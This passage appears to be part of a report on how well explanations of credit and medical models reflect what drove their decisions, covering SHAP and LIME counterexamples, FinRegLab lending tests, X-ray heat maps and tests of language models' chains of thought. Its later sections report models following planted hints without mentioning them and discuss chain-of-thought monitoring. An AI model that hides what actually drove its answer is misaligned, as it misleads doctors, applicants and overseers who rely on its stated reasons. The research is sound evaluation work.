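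A coin toss achieves 50% on both. The result is a worst case over every model in the class, so it does not mean that SHAP misleads half of all applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for one family of simple curves, where the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction 25% to 50% of the time.

They then trained neural networks on eight public data sets, including one of credit approvals. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to guessing in almost every test, while LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data. Part of this result may come from the researchers predicting the direction from the attribution alone, without using whether the person was above or below the baseline. By the formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, even a linear model's SHAP value changes sign at the average, although the effect of a raise stays the same. Someone who took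 this into account would do better on simple models. The theorem does not have this problem, because it allows any reading of the attributions for a given applicant.

The simplest way around the theorem is to change the input and run the model again. One prediction at $45,000 is enough to distinguish model A from model B. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature at all, a monitor can try *n* random values within a range of width δ. If the model's output changes by at most *L* per unit of the feature, she will detect a reaction of size ε with a probability of

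$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and a reaction of 0.01, five tries give a probability of 92%. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several features can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray with over 90% sensitivity would take about 20,000 predictions. A bank or hospital can run that many for an important question, but a refused applicant usually cannot query the model at all.

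### An irrelevant feature with the larger score

A single patient's SHAP values can also rank the wrong feature first. In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva began to publish small models in which this happens. The invented sepsis model below is adapted from an example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), rescaled to percentages. The four kinds of patient are equally common.

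| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Not on antibiotics | 10% | 50% |
| On antibiotics | 40% | 40% |

A model predicts a 40% risk for a patient who has a fever and is on antibiotics. Her fever makes no difference, because everyone on antibiotics gets 40%. Yet her SHAP values are 5 points for fever and 0 for antibiotics. SHAP averages the change each feature makes when added first and when added second. Fever raises the average prediction from 35% to 45% if added first and changes nothing if added second, so its value is 5. Antibiotics raise the average prediction from 35% to 40% if added first but lower it from 45% to 40% if added after fever, so their value is 0.

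That zero could badly mislead a hospital safety team checking whether the model relied on doctors' orders. A lender that left every feature with a low attribution out of its refusal letters could be misled in the same way.

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Here antibiotics alone guarantee the 40% prediction, so fever is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one in functions with yes-or-no inputs and any number of variables.

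One reply is that SHAP is meant to measure how much the average prediction changes as each fact becomes known. A fever does change that average when nobody knows yet whether the patient is on antibiotics. This defends the calculation, but it is little help to a doctor who reads the list as an account of what mattered for her patient.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also considers the objections that other definitions of Shapley values exist and that the examples are too simple. Switching between the interventional and conditional definitions does not help in the sepsis example, because fever and antibiotics are independent and both definitions give the same values. Using a single reference patient with neither feature does not help either, because fever then gets 20 points and antibiotics 10. The objection about simplicity is stronger, because the proofs show that such cases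 exist but not how often they occur in hospital or credit models.

The critics have since proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's rule. Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the function *v(S)*, the average prediction when only the features in *S* are known. One replacement gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the sepsis example, antibiotics then get a score of 1 and fever gets 0. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the proposed functions are at least as hard to compute as the old one. The new scores also no longer divide up the 5-point difference between the patient's risk and the average, so a lender could not use them to say how much each factor lowered an applicant's score.

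### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Even a faithful explanation may not help an applicant who believes the lender misjudged her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, proved this for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (rules that almost always produce the same decision for similar cases). They call a decision correct if the lender would have made it knowing the applicant's true features and the true probability of repayment for people like her.

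The researchers consider an applicant who notices that an explanation conflicts with common sense. For example, one model trained on 800 German credit records refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. The model was a decision tree grown without a size limit, and it was 68% accurate, whereas approving everyone would have been 70% accurate.

The absurdity proves that the model made a mistake about her or someone similar, but not that refusing her was the mistake. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 50%. An applicant's true chance is 20%, the model estimates 40%, and the lender refuses her. A very similar man has a true chance of 26%, but the model estimates 52%, so the lender approves him. She can rightly complain that the lender treated two similar people differently, but it should have refused both,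 so the mistake was approving him.

The proof establishes even less for LIME. A coefficient with the wrong sign can show that some nearby predicted probability is inaccurate, but every nearby decision may still be correct. The theorems do not cover SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold for other methods but have not proved it.

They also exclude decisions that are wrong for ethical reasons. If a faithful explanation shows that a lender refused someone because of her ethnicity, she has grounds for a complaint whether or not the prediction was accurate. The result therefore limits what explanations can prove about prediction errors, but not what they can prove about unlawful reasons.

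Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other evidence for overturning a prediction. An applicant could prove that a value in her record is wrong and that the model would approve her with the right one. She could supply relevant facts that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job. Or the lender could train many equally good models and tell her how many would have approved her.

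The last kind of evidence, a split vote among equally good models, is a good reason for a person to review her case, but it doesn't prove that the lender should reverse its decision. Suppose 30 of 100 such models approve her and 70 refuse her. Either the 30 or the 70 must be wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. But the vote doesn't show which group is wrong, and if the 70 are right, the lender was right to refuse her.

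The same researchers want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative records. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a similar proposal, after arguing that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. An applicant could then enter her record without the disputed missed payment and see immediately whether correcting the record was worth the trouble.

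### The argument for using interpretable models instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says institutions should avoid these problems by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so a lender could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation gives some people a false account of how their case was decided.

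An explanation that is itself a substitute model, such as a scorecard, could replace a neural network if the two agreed on every applicant. But a statement about one person, such as "We would have approved you without the missed payment", can be completely accurate without predicting anyone else's result. Such a statement is faithful but incomplete, and the applicant may draw conclusions that it does not support.

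False explanations are a real danger, although a lender can catch some of them. If a substitute scorecard agrees with the network on 95% of decisions, the lender can run both and find the other 5%. It is harder to find applicants whom both models refuse for different reasons. In the earlier example of a model that refuses people by postcode, a scorecard based on debt might agree on nearly every refusal and still give the wrong reason each time.

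Rudin's recommendation also depends on how well interpretable models predict. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) claims that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model. This is a claim about evidence, and no theorem settles it. It is more plausible where many models predict equally well, because an institution can then choose among them on other grounds, including interpretability, as Freiesleben and colleagues note. But there is no guarantee that any of them will be simple enough to read.

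Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reply that complex models that perform better could improve how banks manage risk and serve customers. The comparisons of Epic's two sepsis models and of Nair and colleagues' two networks do not settle this disagreement, because neither was a fair test of an interpretable model against an opaque one.

Choosing an interpretable model can do harm when a complex one predicts better. Suppose an opaque sepsis model catches 80 of every 100 cases and the best interpretable one catches 75, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the interpretable model will miss five more cases in every 100. It would need good reason to expect that staff who can read the model will prevent at least as much harm, for instance by noticing that it depends on antibiotic orders.

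An interpretable model also solves only some of the problems in this section. Anyone can see from a scorecard that it uses income and not the postcode, and that a higher income adds points. But the lender still has to choose a comparison group for its reason codes, and income may be correlated with ethnicity. The applicant can see that a missed payment took 25 points off her score, but she can't tell from the scorecard whether 25 is the right number.

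Institutions can also combine the two kinds of model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors, which suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. A bank could likewise make its decisions with a scorecard and send an application to a loan officer whenever a boosted-tree model disagrees.

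## Tests of feature explanations on real models

The theorems show that SHAP values can mislead people about some models, but not how often this happens with the models that banks and hospitals use. Researchers have investigated this with experiments on credit and medical imaging models. These experiments involve no human readers, so they test only faithfulness.

### Removing what the explanation names

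If a feature drove a prediction, removing it should change the prediction. The deletion test applies this idea to heat maps. The software blanks out the 5% of the image that the map rates most important, records the model's confidence, blanks out the next 5%, and continues until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, confidence falls early, so the area under the confidence curve is small. The opposite test, insertion, starts with an empty image and restores the most important parts first. Researchers compare the results of both tests with those from removing or restoring parts in random order.

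The software has to put something in place of the parts it removes. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much this choice matters on breast MRI scans. Their model was a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or made the network ignore them. The table shows the areas for deletion, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful.

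| Method of removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Network ignores the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, both maps looked about as good as a random order. The black was darker than anything in a real scan, and the network's confidence probably fell because the image looked so strange, whichever patches were missing. When the network ignored the patches instead, both maps clearly beat the random order. The same maps could therefore pass or fail depending on how the tester removes patches. Interventional SHAP values have a similar weakness because they rely on impossible records.

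The network in this study was only 57% accurate at sorting scans into three classes. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that an explanation should be faithful to a poor model too, but the methods might rank differently on a better one. They also mention an older solution by Hooker and colleagues (2019), who removed the top-rated features and retrained the model so that the altered images were no longer unfamiliar to it. Several methods then did little better than a random ranking. But retraining produces a new model, which may have learned to use the remaining features.

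Researchers can also plant a feature in the data so that they know what a correct explanation should show. They might add a small mark to the X-rays of all the sick patients in the training data, confirm that the prediction flips when the mark is removed, and check whether the heat map highlights it. Chen and colleagues' simulated drug response was a test of this kind, with 40 genes as the planted answer. However, a method that finds a conspicuous mark could still miss a subtler fault that nobody planted.

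### Reasons for refusing a credit card

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with researchers at Stanford to test explanation tools on real lending data. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict serious trouble with any credit card within two years. Two were fairly simple, one of them a logistic regression. The other two, a boosted-tree model and a large neural network, used 652 features.

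The researchers picked 3,000 applicants whom the boosted-tree model gave a risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies supplied tools, and the researchers added four versions of open-source software. They used each of the nine tools to identify the four features most responsible for each refusal. Six tools used SHAP and three used LIME.

Nobody knew the right answers, because the data were real. The researchers therefore compared the named features with four random ones in two tests:

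- In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with almost the same values on the four features. If the model approved this neighbour, something else must have mattered for the refusal.
- In the perturbation test, they moved the four features in the applicant's favour and recorded how far her predicted risk fell.

The table gives the averages. Its first row covers the four tools that picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning the features that raised the risk most.

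| | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: change in risk | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Four random features | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

These four SHAP tools did well on the complex models. Changing the features they named also reduced the risk by more than changing the most closely correlated features did, so the tools had not merely picked proxies for the features that mattered. LIME's features did little better than random ones in the neighbour test, and changing them increased the average risk slightly. On the logistic regression, however, changing LIME's features reduced the risk by more than changing SHAP's did. Blattner and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME fits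 a linear approximation, which suits a linear model.

Two SHAP tools ranked features by absolute size, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. This setting can put a feature that helped the applicant on a list of reasons for refusing her, and it made a large difference. With the complex models, roughly 15% to 24% of these two tools' neighbours gained approval, compared with 3% to 6% for the other four SHAP tools. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked by absolute size, which may explain part of LIME's poor result. It probably does not explain the whole result, because even the best LIME tool had 20% of its neighbours approved.

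An explanation can also pass the neighbour test when it names the wrong reason. In the earlier example, a model refuses people by postcode, and those people also tend to have large debts. If the explanation wrongly names debt, most neighbours with similar debts will live in the same postcodes, and the model will refuse them too. The perturbation test would catch this mistake, because lowering the debt would not change the model's decision. But the perturbation test understates the effect of features that move together in real life, because it changes them separately, so a lender that validates its reasons for refusal needs both tests.

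An applicant could receive four accurate reasons for a refusal, act on all of them and still be refused. For the complex models, changing the four features that the best SHAP tools named brought only 13% of refused applicants under the cut-off. Some refused applicants had very high risks, and when a model uses hundreds of features, each one has little effect. The researchers also asked the companies for a realistic path to approval within a year. For the complex models, these paths often failed to reverse the refusal unless they included many features or impractically large changes.

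The companies also identified the features that contributed most to differences between racial and ethnic groups in the models' predictions, and some tools did this well. Two companies proposed dropping these features. In a workshop paper on this part of the project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that dropping them did not make the models fairer and often made the predictions much worse. Identifying the features was not enough to fix the differences, presumably because the remaining features carried much of the same information. Software that searched for alternative models automatically, for instance by training for accuracy and fairness together, did better.

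### When two tools give different lists

The FinRegLab study compared the lists of four features that different tools gave to explain why a model refused an applicant. On the complex models, two SHAP tools of the better kind shared an average of only 1.8 features, so two lenders using the same model could give the same applicant different reasons. The average was 2.4 for the logistic regression. Two LIME tools shared an average of just 0.3 features on the complex models.

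Some of this disagreement is harmless. A complex credit model may have separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools can pick different ones for the same underlying reason. When Blattner and colleagues grouped the features into broader categories by description, the better SHAP tools agreed on 2.25 of the four. A refusal letter uses similarly broad reasons, so an applicant would see less disagreement than a monitor who compares the raw lists. But letters based on two different tools would still differ on nearly half of their reasons, and the choice of baseline might account for some of that difference.

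The size of the features matters for images as well. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which rated whole regions of an image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rated single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed less on text and tables of data than on images, so their high correlation on image regions does not show that they would agree as closely on credit records.

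A lender could average the results of different explanation methods. Pratama and Tseng (2026) did this with SHAP and LIME in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, using a credit model built from 32,581 public loan records. Overall, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Pratama and Tseng conclude that the averaged ranking is not a consensus, and that it would be safer to list the features both methods pick without ranking them.

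SHAP and LIME measure different things, as the toy credit model showed, so they can disagree even when both are faithful to the model. A lender that has to choose between two lists can learn more by running the perturbation test on its own model than by averaging the lists.

In Pratama and Tseng's explanations, income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the others. They also consider this a sign of instability, but it isn't necessarily one, because even in a linear model a feature's SHAP values change sign at the feature's average.

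The researchers also found that a previous default ranked sixteenth of the 17 features in their model. They attribute this to the lender's own loan grade, which ranked second and already reflects earlier defaults. A refusal letter that gave the grade as the reason would be faithful to the model, but the applicant would not learn that an old default had lowered her grade.

All of these tests assume that the lender is honest. Pratama and Tseng note that someone who wants to hide a model's bias can make both SHAP and LIME produce innocent-looking explanations.

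### Heat maps on chest X-rays

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for heat maps: replace the network's learned numbers with random ones and draw the map again. A map that reflects what the network learned should change completely. Some kinds of map barely changed, so they must have been showing mostly the outlines in the image itself. A doctor could easily have found such a map convincing. The check can expose a bad method, but a map can pass because it depends on the network and still misrepresent it.

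In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published a chest X-ray benchmark that compared heat maps with areas outlined by radiologists. The maps located disease less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reuses this benchmark and adds two newer tests. Chapagai and colleagues used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to train a convolutional network, which builds up patterns from small neighbouring areas of an image, and a vision transformer. They then tried both models on X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

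On the 520 findings in the benchmark, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outlined area 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists scored 88.8%. Results varied greatly between conditions. For the convolutional network, the rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% for thickened lung linings in Hanoi.

These figures measure plausibility. A map that highlights the wrong place may be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the network used the wrong place. Both networks' maps passed the check with random numbers, so they did depend on what the networks had learned.

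Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether the maps could warn a hospital of wrong results. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the background. They compared this with the network's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the threshold for a flag. The table shows how well each measure separated correct flags from false alarms for the convolutional network. The values are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

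| Hospital | Map's concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were useful only in Hanoi, and even there the network's confidence was more useful. The researchers then used NIH data to build an error detector based on the network's confidence and on how stable its predictions were when they slightly altered the image. Adding the map barely improved this detector at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse. In the NIH data, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi those flags were right more often.

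This is good evidence against using that measure as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence against heat maps in general. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be, so the measure had few obvious mistakes to catch. It also could not distinguish the right part of a lung from the wrong part, a difference a radiologist might notice at a glance.

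At the NIH, the convolutional network caught 42% of cases of oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, but at Stanford it caught fewer than 1% at the same threshold. A hospital safety team could discover this serious fault by counting missed cases in a sample of X-rays that radiologists had already labelled. A heat map beside each flag would not have revealed it, because the network had not flagged the missed patients.

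### Putting attributions into words

A language model can introduce errors when it turns even a faithful list of features into prose. In August 2026, Pratama and Tseng checked a paragraph about one loan application written by Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% risk of default. The prompt listed the four leading factors and marked each as increasing or decreasing the risk.

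| Factor | Effect according to the attributions | Effect according to Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | Raised the risk most | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
| Business venture | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk |
| Income | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk |
| Age | Lowered the risk slightly | Raised the risk |

Phi-2 got the direction wrong for three of the four factors it named and left out the most important one. Its claim about age was wrong, and age was not among the four factors it was supposed to explain. The paragraph it wrote is still plausible, because a loan officer would naturally worry about the income of someone who wants to borrow a full year's pay. But a US lender that put these reasons in a refusal letter would probably breach Regulation B, because the letter would leave out the principal reason.

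Pratama and Tseng suspect, but did not test, that Phi-2 relied on general beliefs about credit (for example, that ventures are risky) where these conflicted with the figures in the prompt. They also stress that one case cannot show how often such errors happen, and Phi-2 is too small to be a good guide to larger models.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) does give error rates, but for an easier task. The study used LendingClub loans and two credit models, a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model. The researchers gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a ranked list of features for each of 500 borrowers and asked for the list back in the same order. Only one of the 3,000 answers contained an error: Claude changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name. The language models only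 had to copy the list, without writing sentences or saying whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, which is where Phi-2 failed.

The researchers then withheld the ranking and gave the language models only the borrower's details and the predicted risk. The models had to name the four features that mattered most. In some runs, they were also given two other borrowers with the correct answers. The table shows the average share of the four features that the models identified correctly.

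| | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would get about 17% right. Without examples, the language models did about as well as random guessing or worse, and none of their nearly 3,000 answers included all four correct features. They had no access to the credit model, so they could only list features that usually matter in lending, which may differ from those that affected its prediction for a particular borrower.

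Another possible cause of the very low scores for the logistic regression is how Geng and colleagues ranked its features. They multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's value, without subtracting an average. Unless they had centred the values first, this compares each borrower with someone whose credit score and income are both zero. A language model that sensibly compared the borrower with a typical applicant would then have lost marks for it. The boosted-tree results do not have this problem, because the researchers used SHAP values as the reference.

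A lender would want a large language model to write a full paragraph from a correct list of features, but neither study measured how often a model makes mistakes when it does this. Until someone measures it, a lender can check each paragraph with ordinary software. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks: every feature in the text must be on the list, each must have the right direction, and the most important one must appear. Their example fails all three. If a paragraph fails, the lender can instead send a fixed sentence for each feature, much as lenders with scorecards have long done with reason codes.

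## Tests of language models that explain their own answers

When a language model puts another model's SHAP values into words, a lender can check the text against those values. The lender has no such values to check against if the language model assesses the application itself and gives its own reasons. Researchers therefore change the prompt or the written reasoning and check whether the effect on the answer fits the stated reasons. Most of these tests use medical examination questions, because the correct answers are known and changes are easy to count.

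### Adding a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as "a colleague thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the new explanation mentions the hint.

This kind of test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified A in their explanations without mentioning the pattern.

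Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two of these models by giving them hints. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also from 2025, researchers from several companies argued that the chains are still useful because models need to write out their work on hard tasks, which gives people a chance to notice misbehaviour. They warned that changes in training could remove this chance.

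Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested both kinds of hint on GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The pattern in the examples no longer had much effect. After three examples with the answer B, the models chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions where it was wrong, though three examples may be too few to establish a pattern. An explicit hint such as "the correct answer is B" had a large effect, even when the hint was wrong.

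| | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. Mentioning the hint therefore did not make its answers safer, although a doctor who read the explanation would have known to discount the answer. Claude never mentioned correct hints, even though they raised its accuracy from 89% to 100%.

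The zeros for GPT-5 and Gemini do not prove that their explanations were false. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, and the software counted a mention only if the text matched certain phrases containing the word "hint" or "hinted". Both models normally reason at length before replying, so they may have mentioned the hint in text the researchers did not see. An explanation can also leave out one influence and still be right about the others.

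Whether the chain reveals a hint also depends on the kind of hint. A model can copy "the answer is B" without any reasoning, so the hint need not appear in the chain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this argument in 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It gave models hints that were too complicated to use without working through them, and the chains almost always contained that work. A monitor may therefore be more likely to detect a complicated calculation than a simple prejudice.

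Suppose a loan application includes a note saying that the branch manager recommends refusal, and a language model refuses the applicant because of the note. Regulation B would not allow a refusal letter that mentions only her debts, because the letter would leave out the principal reason. The lender can't count on the model to mention the note, but it can test the note's influence by deleting it and running the application again.

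### Removing the evidence behind a step

Afolabi and colleagues also tested the reasons that the models did give. For each question, a model listed up to five reasoning steps and copied a short quotation from the question to support each one. The software then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. The researchers counted a step as causal if the answer changed, and calculated the average share of causal steps:

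$$\text{causal density}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_i^{(-t)}\neq\hat y_i\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the number of questions and $T_i$ is the number of steps for question *i*. The model's original answer is $\hat y_i$, and $\hat y_i^{(-t)}$ is its answer without the quotation for step *t*. The last term is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same.

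The result was 10% for GPT-5, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) repeats the finding as "only around ten percent of chain-of-thought steps are individually causal". This is easy to misread, because the software removed evidence from the question and never altered the written reasoning. The figure therefore measures how often the answer depended on a single quotation, not whether the models used their written steps to reach the answer.

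One question describes a six-month-old boy with silver hair, repeated infections and large bubbles containing microbes inside his white blood cells. The first step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". If those words are removed, the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. His hair and blood cells also point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. A good doctor would still give the same diagnosis, and could truthfully list the infections as one of her reasons. Jiang and colleagues point out that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information available elsewhere.

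Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing steps improved the answers more often than it harmed them, which they consider likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But they are comparing percentages of groups of very different sizes. Removing a quotation corrected GPT-5's answer 31% of the time on the 8 questions it had got wrong, and spoiled its answer 5% of the time on the 92 it had got right. Overall, removing quotations lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 92% to 90%, Gemini's from 89% to 84% and Claude's from 86% to 78%. The evidence the models cited was therefore of some use to them.

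### Correct answers with lower faithfulness scores

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and named up to five clinical concepts as the reasons for its answer. The researchers removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

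In one example, GPT-4o-mini considers a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. It concludes that she has DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and will probably have low levels of parathyroid hormone (hypoparathyroidism). The answer stays the same when the researchers remove the references to her jaw and palate, so they classify her facial features as cited but unused. Removing the heart defect changes the answer. The researchers also count DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as concepts that drove the answer, which gives a score of three out of five. But neither term appears in the case as they present it, so it is unclear what they removed.

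Bolla and colleagues found, surprisingly, that explanations were less faithful by this measure when the answers were correct. The average score was 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the six models. Scores were also lower when a model answered more consistently over ten runs. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

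An easy case often has several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them doesn't change the answer. Having several clues strengthens the diagnosis, and each can still be a real reason for it.

The other explanation is that an unsure model can change its answer for no particular reason. Suppose a model answers A on 70% of runs and B on the other 30%. Two runs on the same question then disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the model answers A on 95% of runs, they disagree only 9.5% of the time. The unsure model would get a much higher faithfulness score, even if its stated reasons had nothing to do with its answers. Models tend to be less sure of answers that turn out to be wrong, so these changes could produce the same pattern. Even with the randomness switched off, a small edit could change an answer the model was unsure of.

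Bolla and colleagues provide a rough check on this, because they also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question without changing its clinical content and measured how often the answers stayed the same. The table compares the changes.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed without a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
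| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For three of the models, removing a concept the model had cited as a reason changed the answer no more often than harmless rewording did. For the other three, it changed the answer more often, so at least some of the concepts they cited probably mattered. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question, and GPT-4o-mini may have changed the meaning by mistake. A better control would remove a phrase of the same length that the model had not cited. Without that control, a score of 23.3% could be too high because of random changes or too low because of redundant clues.

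Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They warn that agreement between models may hide different reasoning. But repeated runs of a single model also shared only about 3% to 13% of their concepts, so much of the disagreement may come from different names for the same thing, such as "cleft palate" and "facial abnormalities".

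### Changing a clinical fact or a reasoning step

A researcher can also change a fact instead of removing it. In one example from *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. It correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" and asked again. The new chain of thought still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the model gave the same answer.

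They made similar changes to 200 questions from each of four medical collections. They swapped "mild" and "severe", turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or changed the patient's age or sex. For each change, they recorded whether the chain mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The table gives the results for eleven models whose chains they had stored.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
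|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The study's main result is the 72.9% figure, which the researchers call the chain-decoupling rate. Unlike Afolabi and Bolla, they do not treat an unchanged answer as a fault. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither found that the change clearly made a different answer correct. The researchers' criticism is that the chains did not reflect the new facts. To check whether the software had missed paraphrases, they had another language model judge the chains by meaning, and the rate was almost the same, at 74.3%.

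However, an explanation that leaves out a fact is not always faulty. If a question asks which drug treats a certain infection and the patient's age changes from 30 to 70, a sound explanation may not need to mention age. The mountain sickness chain was worse because it repeated the old fact after the question had changed. The 72.9% includes both kinds of case, so it doesn't show how often the models misread the question.

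The 16.6% of cases in which the new fact changed the answer but the chain never mentioned it deserve at least as much attention. If a model's recommendation changes with the patient's sex but its explanation doesn't mention sex, a hospital safety team could not detect the effect by reading explanations. The team would have to compare the answers for matched patients, as a bank monitor would compare refusal rates.

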